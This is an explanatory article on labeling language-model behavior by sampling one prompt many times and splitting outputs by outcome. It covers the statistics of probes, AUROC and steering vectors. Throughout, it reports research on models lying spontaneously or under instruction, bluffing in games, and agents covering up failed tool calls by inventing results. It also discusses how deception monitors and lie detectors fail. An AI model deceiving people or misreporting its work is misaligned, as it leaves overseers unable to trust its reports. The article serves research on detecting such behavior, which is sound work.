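# Labeling a language model's behavior by sampling one prompt many times and splitting the samples by outcome

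## What the method is and what it is meant to show

A same-prompt split is a dataset made by sampling a language model many times on one prompt and dividing the samples by outcome. A sample (some papers say rollout) is one complete output that the model generates from the prompt. The outcome is the behavior of interest, coded 1 if it occurred in that sample and 0 if it did not. For example, suppose a researcher studying refusal sends a model the same borderline request 30 times, and the model refuses 12 times and answers 18 times. The 12 refusals have outcome 1 and the 18 answers have outcome 0, so the two groups differ in what the model did even though the prompt was the same. Researchers usually repeat the procedure over many prompts.

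The purpose is to compare the model's internal states in the two groups. A stable difference between refusals and answers, or between lies and honest replies, might let a monitor detect the behavior or an engineer prevent it. The difference's usefulness depends on where it comes from.

Mixed behavior on a single prompt is common enough to study. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Most requests got the same label all 20 times, so the method works on a minority of prompts, mainly those near the boundary between what the model will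 and won't do.

### How one prompt gives many outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of the string "so long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the string, and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Every draw changes the probabilities for later draws, because the model conditions on its own output as well as on the prompt.

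Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draws are. The model's last step gives each possible token w a score z(w), and a formula in the slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture converts the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(w′)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens w′ in the vocabulary. The gaps between scores widen as T falls and narrow as it rises. Suppose the reply to the borderline request can begin only with "Sorry" or "Here", with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 at T = 1. These become 0.31 and 0.69 at T = 0.5, and 0.45 and 0.55 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the software picks "Here" every time, and most of the variation needed to split samples from the same prompt disappears. Larsen's data show this pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, where the share of requests with mixed labels across five repeats rose from 5.1%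 at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

The outcome probability is the chance that the outcome will be 1, given the prompt and the tokens generated so far. The propensity is the outcome probability before the model generates any tokens. In the opening case, the best estimate of the propensity to refuse is 12/30, or 0.4.

### Activations, and what researchers do with them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as the representation that passes from one layer to the next. In models of modest size, each vector has a few thousand entries. An activation depends only on the text up to its own position.

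The simplest way to compare two groups of activations is to subtract one average from the other. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did so for models that sometimes call an external tool and sometimes do not. With h for an activation at a chosen layer and position, the difference of means is

v = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average of h over the samples with outcome 1 and μ₀ the average over those with outcome 0. In the opening case v points from the average answer toward the average refusal. Some difference will always appear, even if the researcher divides the 30 samples by coin toss, so a nonzero v is no finding on its own.

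A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The usual choice is logistic regression:

ŷ = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. With few samples and long activation vectors, the predictions will fit perfectly, whatever the labels mean. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the probes separated their training data without error in every setting, because each activation had 2,560 to 4,096 entries and the training sets held only about 260 to 1,100 examples. Only performance on samples left out of training therefore counts as evidence.

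The usual measure of that performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) writes it as a probability:

AUROC = Pr[s(x₁) > s(x₀)]

where s is the probe's score, x₁ a random case with label 1 and x₀ a random case with label 0. Ties count as one half. Twelve refusals and 18 answers make 216 pairs, and a probe that scores the refusal higher in 162 of them has an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well under 0.5 means that the probe ranks the cases backwards.

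Steering uses the same vector v to change behavior. During generation the researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run on the altered value. A positive α should push the model toward refusal and a negative α away from it. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the activation differences between positive and negative examples of a behavior and added the result at every token after the user's prompt, and much later work builds on that recipe.

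### Why the prompt has to stay the same

None of these tools requires a same-prompt split. Most researchers get their two groups by changing the prompt, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines the widely used difference of means as a comparison of two prompt sets. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this for free-form text by using the same question with two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), one to elicit a behavior such as sycophancy and one to elicit its opposite. This approach takes little compute, yields groups of equal size, and works for behavior that the model would rarely show unasked.

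The model's input differs between the two groups, so its activations would differ even if it behaved identically in both. Hundia and colleagues reduce this problem in some of their comparisons by removing the system prompt before computing the activations, but the two responses were still written under opposite instructions.

A label that comes from the instruction can also be wrong about the behavior. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how often "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied", when both instructions are equally frequent:

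agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, the two labels agree in only 77.5% of cases. Jayabahu also ran probes over inserted responses that stated no answer, so none could be a lie, and the probes still distinguished the two instructions. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC on such data without detecting lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance for the instruction-pair probes common in deception research.

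von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measured what happens when the difference in prompts goes away. They collected true answers from models under an ordinary assistant prompt and false answers from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther, so the system prompt alone gave away the label. Then they placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of one existing probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of another from 0.901 to 0.328. A probe whose training data paired honest and dishonest replies to an identical context hardly moved, from 0.906 to 0.901.

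That contrast favors fixed prompts but is not a clean test of them. After a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is also less probable and less obedient than the false one, and von Klinski and colleagues suspect that both contributed to the collapse. Holding the context fixed removes one confounder but leaves others. The probe that held steady did very badly (0.032) on a separate test in which the true answer broke a formatting instruction.

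Labeling by outcome means labeling each sample by what the model did, instead of by what it was instructed to do. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, computed one direction from lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction and another from lies it told when a scenario gave it an incentive to lie but no instruction. Over the response tokens, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction and chance gave 0.011. The directions therefore overlap, at least in this one model, but instructed lying is only a partial substitute for spontaneous lying.

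If a researcher pools samples from many prompts, a probe can score well by recognizing the prompt, even with outcome labels, because some prompts produce far more refusals or errors than others. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) describes a score with an AUROC of 0.9 over 20 answers to two questions, but 0.5 within each question. This can happen if, for example, the model gets the first question right nine times in ten and the second once in ten, and every answer to the first question receives the same high score and every answer to the second the same low one. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the score then orders 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on 18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.9.

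Splitting samples from the same prompt keeps differences between prompts from being mistaken for differences between outcomes, provided that the researcher compares outcomes within each prompt before averaging over prompts. An activation is roughly the sum of a part that depends on the prompt, a part associated with the outcome, and a remainder. For a single prompt, subtracting the average activation for answers from the average for refusals cancels the first part exactly. Pooling samples from all the prompts before subtracting cancels it only if every prompt contributes the same mix of outcomes. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) ensure that balance in situations that reward deception, such as a card game with bluffing. They sample a model repeatedly from the same state of the game and keep one honest and one deceptive output whenever both occur.

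### Three explanations of a difference

The refusals and the answers in the opening case may have different activations even though they come from the same prompt. There are three competing explanations for this.

The first is an upstream decision, a shift in the outcome probability that is readable in the activations and comes before the words that state the outcome. Activations over the prompt are identical in every sample, so a shift that separates one sample from another has to begin in the generated text, perhaps in a passage of reasoning that discusses the dangers of the request without reaching a verdict. Esakkiraja and colleagues offer evidence for something similar. Before a model had written any reasoning, their probes predicted whether it would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four pairings of model and benchmark. But the probes were tested across different requests,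 some of which plainly needed a tool and some of which did not, so the result doesn't show whether a similar signal separates two samples of one request. If one does, a monitor could raise an alarm before the harmful text exists, and steering at that point could prevent it.

One explanation for the different outcomes is that they are only sampling noise. The model gives refusal a probability of 0.4, a random draw determines whether it refuses, and nothing in the earlier state favored the outcome that occurred. Any difference in activations before the decisive draw would then be an accident of the particular 30 samples and would disappear in the next 30. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that, with five samples per scenario, a large share of initially deceptive recommendations became honest when resampled, while honest ones flipped much less often. A fixed propensity is enough to produce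 this pattern, though other explanations also fit. If a model deceives in 20% of samples on a scenario, a deceptive sample has an 80% chance of being followed by an honest one, while an honest sample has only a 20% chance of being followed by a deceptive one. If the outcomes are pure sampling noise, a monitor can identify risky prompts but cannot predict which samples will go wrong. Prevention then means lowering the propensity itself, for instance by further training, or checking each output once it is written.

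If token commitment is the explanation, the difference between outcomes lies in the text. A sample that opens with "Sorry" tends to continue as a refusal, and its activations differ from those of a sample that opens with "Here" because the words differ. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares the early parts of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Over 237 such pairs, a probe on the activations picked out the correct answer 71% of the time, and a simple classifier using only word frequencies in the same tokens did so 76% of the time. If that is typical, a monitor that reads the text will do as well as a probe and cost less to run. Preventing the behavior would mean detecting the opening words and regenerating from before them. A steering vector built from such data might mostly encode apologetic words.

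These accounts can all be true of one sample. In the earlier example, the model refuses a request 40% of the time. If 40% of its replies begin with "Sorry" and 95% of those end in refusal, while the other 60% begin with "Here" and only 3% of those do, the overall refusal rate is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.03, or about 0.4. Chance picks the first word, and that word largely determines the outcome. A random draw could also shift the model toward refusal partway through its reasoning, before it has mentioned any verdict. The model might lean that way for several sentences before writing an apology that settles the rest of the reply. In that sample, a probe could detect the leaning only between the draw and the apology, and a monitor run at the prompt would find no sign of the outcome.

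## What can differ between two samples of the same prompt

Two samples of the same prompt have the same input and weights, so they can differ only through randomness. In an ordinary language model, that randomness comes from sampling tokens, so the activations can differ only after the samples draw different tokens. The randomness also limits how well anyone can predict an outcome before generation starts.

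### The text so far fixes the activations

Number the tokens of the prompt and the output together as x₁, x₂ and so on, and write h(ℓ, t) for the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The model begins by looking up a vector for each token, so h(0, t) depends only on x_t and its position. Every later layer computes the activation at position t from the previous layer's activations at positions 1 to t. Later positions play no part, because attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, runs only from left to right. So if the activations in one layer are a fixed function of the tokens up to their own position, those in the next layer are too. Repeating the argument up the stack gives

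h(ℓ, t) = F_ℓ(x₁, …, x_t)

where the model's weights determine the function F_ℓ. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, state this property for the last layer.

Randomness enters only after this computation, when the software draws the next token. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) describes the next input vector as "strictly coupled" to the selected token, so the draw affects later computation only through that token. Most software also caches intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, but these are functions of the same tokens and add no information.

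Suppose one reply to the borderline request begins "That is a risky request" and another begins "That is a common question". The two samples have identical activations in every layer over the prompt and over "That is a", including the activation at "a" from which the model computed the probabilities of "risky" and "common". Their activations first differ at "risky" and "common".

For a single prompt, μ₁ and μ₀ are therefore the same vector at every prompt position, and the difference of means there is exactly zero. This is a useful check on the data, because if the difference is not zero, either the prompts were not identical or the software processed the two groups differently.

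After the first differing token, the activations always differ. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts give different activations, and found no exception in billions of tests on six models. They also recovered the exact text from the activations. Słowikowski and Majewski, using another method on the small model GPT-2, recovered 97.5% of ten-token passages without an error. The activations of refusals and answers will therefore differ once the texts do, whether or not a decision came first.

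Activations may still be more useful than the words. The model has already processed the text, so a simple probe may be able to read off a property, such as how likely a refusal has become, that would take a lot of computation to work out from the words alone. An upstream decision has to be such a property, a function of the text already written that a human reader might not notice.

### A drawn token and an inserted token leave the same state

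The function F_ℓ takes tokens as input, but not their source. If a researcher types "risky" after "That is a", the activations are the same as if the model had sampled the word. They may reflect how improbable the word was, but they would do so equally if the model had sampled it.

Resampling relies on this equivalence. Merrill and Srivastava cut a model's reasoning after each sentence and generate new continuations from the part before the cut to estimate the probability of deception. That part is inserted text, but the estimate is valid for the original sample because the state is the same. For the same reason, researchers can collect activations later by running finished outputs back through the model, as Luikham did.

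Fleuret (2025) explains in *The Free Transformer* that an ordinary language model's only choices are the tokens it generates. The paper's example is a model that writes either positive or negative movie reviews. At each step, the model infers from the words so far which kind of review it is writing, without having made a hidden choice at the start.

Fleuret also gives a simpler example, in which a hidden coin shows 0 or 1 and every symbol in a sequence copies the coin, except that each symbol flips with probability ε. A program given the coin's value writes mostly 1s or mostly 0s from the start. A token-by-token model has no coin, so it gives the first symbol even odds. With ε = 0.1, if that symbol is a 1, the next is a 1 with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and after two 1s the probability is 0.89. The model's finished sequences have the same statistics as the program's. The first few symbols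 determine whether the model writes mostly 1s or mostly 0s, but an analyst who sorted the finished sequences into those two groups could easily conclude that the choice came before the first symbol.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for hidden choices in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked about each number in 200 separate trials. If a model settles on one number in every trial and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. A total near 1 would not prove that a model had settled on a number, because it can reach that total while treating each question separately. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.98, but the larger models in its family scored 0.465 and 1.195.

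Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose the conversation so far fits two secret words, and the correct reply to the next guess depends on which one is the secret. A model that receives only the conversation has a single probability distribution over replies, so it can't be right for both words. The proof allows for a model that acts on the same secret word whenever it gets the same conversation. But that choice would be identical in every sample, so it can't explain why two samples differ.

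*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) defines a "thought" as hidden information that influences the output and is not a deterministic function of the visible input. Ordinary transformers have no thoughts in this sense. But the definition is narrow because it excludes everything a model infers from the text, and a same-prompt split is meant to find those inferences.

### What a pooled difference at the last prompt token measures

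Researchers do get nonzero difference-of-means vectors at the last prompt token. Luikham, for instance, computed one for spontaneous deception and used it for steering. These vectors are nonzero because the data come from many prompts.

Take the same number of samples from every prompt. Let h be a prompt's activation at its last token, p its propensity, p̄ the mean propensity, and E[·] an average over prompts. A prompt contributes to the outcome-1 group in proportion to p and to the outcome-0 group in proportion to 1 − p, so with many samples the group averages are

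μ₁ = E[p h] / p̄

μ₀ = E[(1 − p) h] / (1 − p̄)

Subtracting and putting both terms over a common denominator gives

v = μ₁ − μ₀ = (E[p h] − p̄ E[h]) / (p̄(1 − p̄)) = Cov(p, h) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Each entry of the covariance vector Cov(p, h) measures how strongly one coordinate of the activation varies with the propensity across prompts.

Two prompts and a single coordinate of the activation illustrate the formula. Prompt A has p = 0.9 and h = 3, and prompt B has p = 0.1 and h = 1. With ten samples of each, nine refusals come from A and one from B, so the average h among refusals is 2.8. One answer comes from A and nine from B, so the average among answers is 1.2, a difference of 1.6. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is 1.4 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.4 and dividing by 0.25 gives 1.6.

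This number measures how A differs from B. It can't explain why the model answered A once and refused it nine times, because all ten samples contributed the same value, 3. If the model had always refused A and never refused B, the difference would have been 2, which is the gap between the two prompts. The pooled vector is therefore a weaker version of the ordinary comparison between two sets of prompts, and like that comparison, it picks up anything that happens to vary with propensity, such as topic or length. It may still work for steering if the model uses the same direction to set the propensity.

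With a finite number of samples, the formula holds exactly if the observed frequency of the outcome replaces p. These frequencies will differ by chance even if every prompt has the same propensity, so the vector won't be zero. But if a researcher keeps one sample of each outcome from every prompt, as Merrill and Srivastava do with their game states, every frequency is ½, so the covariance and the vector are both zero.

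### The best possible forecast before generation

Before the first output token, every sample of a prompt has the same activations, so any forecaster must give them all the same prediction. Predicting outcome 1 will be right with probability p, and predicting outcome 0 with probability 1 − p. The better option succeeds with probability max(p, 1 − p), and over many prompts

best accuracy = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

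This ceiling applies to a simple probe, a large neural network trained on every layer, and a person who reads the prompt, because none of them has the results of draws that have not happened yet.

AUROC has a ceiling too. The best possible score is the propensity itself. For two prompts with propensities p > p′, the chance of a refusal from the first and an answer from the second is p(1 − p′), and the chance of the reverse is p′(1 − p). These differ by p − p′, so ranking by propensity beats guessing in proportion to the gap. Averaging over all pairs gives

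best AUROC = ½ + E|p − p′| / (4p̄(1 − p̄))

where p and p′ belong to two prompts chosen independently at random.

Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. The best accuracy is 0.9. The mean gap E|p − p′| is 0.4 and p̄ is 0.5, so the best AUROC is 0.5 + 0.4/1, also 0.9. If instead every prompt has p = 0.5, neither measure can exceed 0.5, however clearly the activations represent the propensity.

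| Propensities across prompts | Best accuracy | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| All 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When every prompt has a refusal propensity of 0.9, a forecaster can reach an accuracy of 0.9 by always predicting refusal, but cannot rank one sample above another. High accuracy may therefore only mean that one outcome is common. A high AUROC before generation, like the values above 0.9 that Esakkiraja and colleagues report for tool calls, requires prompts with very different propensities. Within a single prompt, any forecast made before generation has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

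The ceilings apply to expected performance on new samples, so a probe can exceed them by luck on a small test set. The estimated ceiling on accuracy also tends to be too high when there are few samples per prompt. If the true propensity is 0.5 and a researcher draws five samples, the more frequent outcome will make up 69% of them on average, so the ceiling will appear to be 0.69 instead of 0.5. With 30 samples, it will appear to be 0.57. The five samples per scenario in *Think Before You Lie* are therefore too few to estimate the ceiling well. A probe that clearly beats a well-estimated ceiling is probably using information from after the start of generation, such as the activation at the first output token.

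### Rounding errors

The function F_ℓ is defined exactly, but computers round the results of arithmetic, so the computed value of a long sum depends on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If the order changes between runs, identical prompts can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, where tokens are not chosen at random.

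Samples of the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post on the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 samples had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

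The cause was batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When He substituted routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had attributed the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. As evidence against this, He repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics processor and got the same result to the last bit. If He is right, researchers who run their own models can remove most of the problem, because they control the batches. The problem persists when researchers don't control the batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still reports different outputs at temperature 0 depending on whether a prompt runs alone or in a batch.

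Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model's answers change with processor type, processor count and batch size when it always picks the most probable token. Across 12 combinations of these settings, over 90% of a reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point in the common 16-bit format BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. Answers diverge where two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9% in one run, while in another run both had about 46.6% and "have" was slightly more probable.

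Rounding differences have little effect on a same-prompt split at an ordinary temperature, because the random draw would have separated the samples anyway and rounding only shifts the odds slightly. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 in BF16, the four models' mean accuracy on the same problems varied across configurations with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, part of which is ordinary sampling variation. Average propensities therefore hardly depend on the hardware, though the propensity of a single prompt could shift more.

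Collecting the activations poses a bigger risk. If the software processes refusals in one batch and answers in another, tiny differences in the prompt's activations will correlate with the labels, and a sensitive probe could detect them. Computing the prompt's activations once and reusing them for all samples avoids this.

Running finished outputs back through the model also introduces rounding differences, because the hardware processes a complete text differently from one generated token by token. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation with and without the cache for three open models in FP16, another 16-bit format. The two methods produced different texts in every run, even with the same random seed. In FP32, no token changed. Replaying a saved output can't change its words, only slightly alter the activations, and this does little harm if both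 groups go through the same replay.

### Tool results, hidden reasoning and private state

An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, receives text that it did not write. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) studies agents that run into obstacles and then either report the failure or cover it up, for example by making up a result. In two samples of such a task, a download might fail in one and succeed in the other. The activations are still a function of the text so far, but the first differing token came from the tool, and only one sample contains a failure that the model could hide, so comparing the two is closer to comparing two prompts. A researcher can avoid this by recording the tool's results and replaying them in every sample, or by treating everything up to and including the failed download as the prompt and sampling from there.

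Reasoning models write a long passage of working before the answer, and many services hide it from the user. These hidden tokens are sampled at random like any others, so two samples can start their visible answers with the same word but have different activations at that word because their reasoning differed. The activations are the same only when all the preceding text matches, including the hidden tokens. The pre-generation state is the state before the reasoning, so the ceiling on probes of that state does not apply to a probe that runs after the reasoning but before the answer.

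A model can keep a secret in its hidden reasoning for as long as that reasoning stays in its input. Baldelli and colleagues point out that standard chat systems delete the reasoning after each turn. If a model picks a word for a game of Hangman in its reasoning, the word is therefore gone by the next guess. The agents in their study that kept all their reasoning could in principle retain the word.

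Some generators have private state, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) defines as information that passes from one step to the next without appearing in the output. The paper's example is a program that prints a large number followed by its prime factors. This is easy with private state, because the program can pick the primes first, print their product and then print the primes it has stored. Without private state, it has to factor the number it has just printed. An ordinary language model also lacks private state, so it must work out its own plans from the text.

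Arnon and colleagues also proved that a generator without private state can closely imitate one with k bits of it, if the imitator is about 2ᵏ times as large. Ruling out a few bits of private state therefore requires knowing how the generator works, as well as seeing its outputs.

Fleuret's Free Transformer is designed to have private state. For each token, it draws one of 65,536 values at random and feeds it into the middle of the layer stack. Activations in the lower half depend only on the text, but those in the upper half also depend on the random values, so two samples with the same words can have different activations there. In a test on artificial sequences, where the task was to place a block of letters among underscores, some versions of the model used the random values to set the block's position before writing it. Inserted text is no longer equivalent to text the model sampled,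 because the model has to infer which random values would fit the inserted words. The forecasting ceiling also no longer holds, because a probe on the upper layers could detect a choice that does not yet show in the text.

If researchers add noise to an ordinary model's activations, the text of a sample no longer determines those activations, and reproducing them requires a record of the noise. In one experiment in *Think Before You Lie*, random noise added from the last prompt token onward changed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

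## Collecting the samples and labeling the outcomes

A prompt is useful for a same-prompt split only if its samples include both outcomes. With a propensity of p, all n samples have outcome 1 with probability pⁿ and all have outcome 0 with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

Pr(both outcomes) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model lies 5% of the time on some prompt and the researcher draws 20 samples, the chance of getting both a lie and an honest reply is about 64%. Rarer behavior costs much more:

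| Propensity | Chance of both outcomes in 20 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of both | Average samples to collect ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 14 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 64% | 59 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 18% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 2% | 2,995 | 10,000 |

For a behavior with a propensity of 0.001, collecting ten cases from one prompt takes about 10,000 samples, or 5 million tokens at 500 tokens per sample.

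A researcher who needs only one pair per prompt and has plenty of prompts should draw a few samples from each of many prompts. At a propensity of 0.05, 20,000 samples yield about 640 pairs from 1,000 prompts with 20 samples each, and about 950 pairs from 10,000 prompts with two samples each. But two samples are too few to estimate a prompt's propensity well. With n samples and a propensity of p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a propensity of 0.4, that is 0.22 with five samples and 0.09 with 30.

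Larsen recommends ten samples per prompt for a different purpose, finding the label that a prompt gets most often. For Llama 3.1 8B, one sample matched the majority label of all 20 samples on 92.5% of prompts, and ten samples matched it on 97.8%. This task is easier because most prompts get the same label nearly every time.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed episodes of robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, using only 15 episodes per task. At a failure rate of 5%, nearly half of all tasks would show no failure in 15 episodes, and one model never failed at one task, leaving no failures to compare with its successes. On two benchmarks the fully trained models succeeded so often that the team used early training checkpoints instead. Steering with the resulting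 data still raised one model's average success on ten household tasks from 43% to 80% in new episodes. Small samples can therefore be enough for useful steering, but they are weaker evidence about why episodes fail. On some of the benchmarks, goal positions or whole kitchen layouts changed between episodes, so the failed episodes may simply have had harder scenes.

### Mixed prompts are borderline prompts

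Keeping only the prompts with mixed outcomes changes the population under study. Suppose 900 prompts have a propensity of 0.01 and 100 have a propensity of 0.5. After 20 samples each, about 164 of the low-propensity prompts and all 100 of the others have mixed outcomes, so the share of prompts with a propensity of 0.5 rises from 10% to 38%.

Selection also distorts the estimated propensities. A prompt with a propensity of 0.01 stays in the data only if the behavior occurred at least once in 20 samples, so its observed frequency is at least 5%. To estimate a selected prompt's propensity, researchers should draw new samples for it.

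The borderline prompts may also concentrate in a few topics. Larsen sorted harmful requests by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of 112 requests about copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. Prompts with blatant words such as "bomb" tended to be slightly more stable.

A refusal vector computed from the mixed prompts in such a set would come largely from requests for song lyrics and book passages. The factors that determine whether the model refuses a request for lyrics may not matter when it refuses a request about self-harm, so the vector needs a separate test on prompts where the model's choice is nearly certain.

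### Temperature

Raising the temperature can produce more mixed prompts, meaning prompts whose samples include both outcomes. Suppose the outcome depends on one choice between two tokens, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the rarer token has a probability of 0.19, and the chance of seeing both outcomes in 20 samples rises from 64% to 98%.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten replies each to prompts that seven models had refused when the software always picked the most probable token. At temperature 1, between 3% and 17% of these prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. At temperature 2, the range was 15% to 38%, though on average 91.9% of individual replies were still refusals.

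Much of the change happens in the first few words. In Qwen2.5 7B, 43% of the replies at temperature 2 departed from the model's most probable opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal phrase. A split made at high temperature may therefore contain more cases of token commitment, in which an improbable opening word leads the model into an answer.

High temperatures also produce garbled text. With its standard settings, Llama 3.1 8B produced it in 70.5% of replies at temperature 1.5 and in almost all replies at temperature 2, so Howard and colleagues switched to a different rule for discarding improbable tokens. Garbled text is neither a refusal nor an answer, so researchers should remove it before comparing the groups. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate at temperature 1, and suspects that some replies were too incoherent to count as help.

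The safest choice is to sample at the temperature at which people actually use the model, with the same settings for every sample, because the propensity depends on those settings. Larsen's 20 replies per prompt came from four temperatures, which suits a survey of instability but mixes four propensities.

### Where the labels come from

The most reliable labels come from the true state of an environment. If the model makes a claim about its hand in a card game, software can compare the claim with the cards. Merrill and Srivastava's five deception environments use this kind of check.

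Such labels can be right about every statement and still mislead about the behavior. Jayabahu trained models to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Two of the models each gave every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. Because the bit was random, that answer was false about half the time, so the models appeared to deceive rivals about half the time. Computing the lie rate separately for each value of the bit showed that their answers were constant.

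An automatic verifier applies a fixed rule to the output, such as a unit test for code, an answer key, or a list of refusal phrases. Verifiers take little compute and are consistent, but the rule may fit some models better than others. The list of refusal openings in Howard and colleagues' system missed 2.5% of the refusals by Llama 3.1 8B and 20% of those by Qwen2.5 7B. Across models, most of the missed replies deflected the request, pushed back, or declined in words not on the list.

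A judge model reads each output and labels it according to written instructions, so it can handle behavior that no simple rule captures. Larsen had two judges sort the same 35,005 replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance, and they agreed on 89.1%. Their most common disagreement was over whether a reply was a refusal or a partial answer. The share of prompts that look mixed depends strongly on how partial answers are counted. It averages 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and 11.4% if they count as refusals.

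A judge can also give the same text different labels. Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical replies at temperature 0 for each of 154 prompts, but for nine of those prompts the judge, running at temperature 1, didn't give all five replies the same label. Labeling each distinct text only once, as Howard and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

Researchers need human labels to find out how often a judge model is wrong. Howard and colleagues had three people label 50 replies and compared the majority label with that of a panel of three judge models. The two matched on 45 replies. On each of the other five, the panel labeled the reply a refusal, while the people labeled it an answer by only two votes to one.

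### What label errors do to the difference

Suppose the two groups are equally large and the labeler flips each label at random with probability e. The group labeled 1 then has an average activation of (1 − e)μ₁ + eμ₀, and the group labeled 0 has an average of eμ₁ + (1 − e)μ₀. Subtracting gives

measured difference = (1 − 2e)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The vector keeps its direction but gets shorter. Its length is 80% of the true length when e = 0.1, 50% when e = 0.25, and zero when e = 0.5. The gap between a probe's AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so a probe with a true AUROC of 0.9 appears to have an AUROC of 0.82 when e = 0.1.

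Labeling errors do far more damage when the behavior is rare. If 50 of 1,000 replies are lies and the labeler gets 5% of labels wrong, it will mark about 47 lies and 47 honest replies as lies. Half of the replies labeled as lies are then honest, so the difference between the two groups shrinks by about half instead of by 10%.

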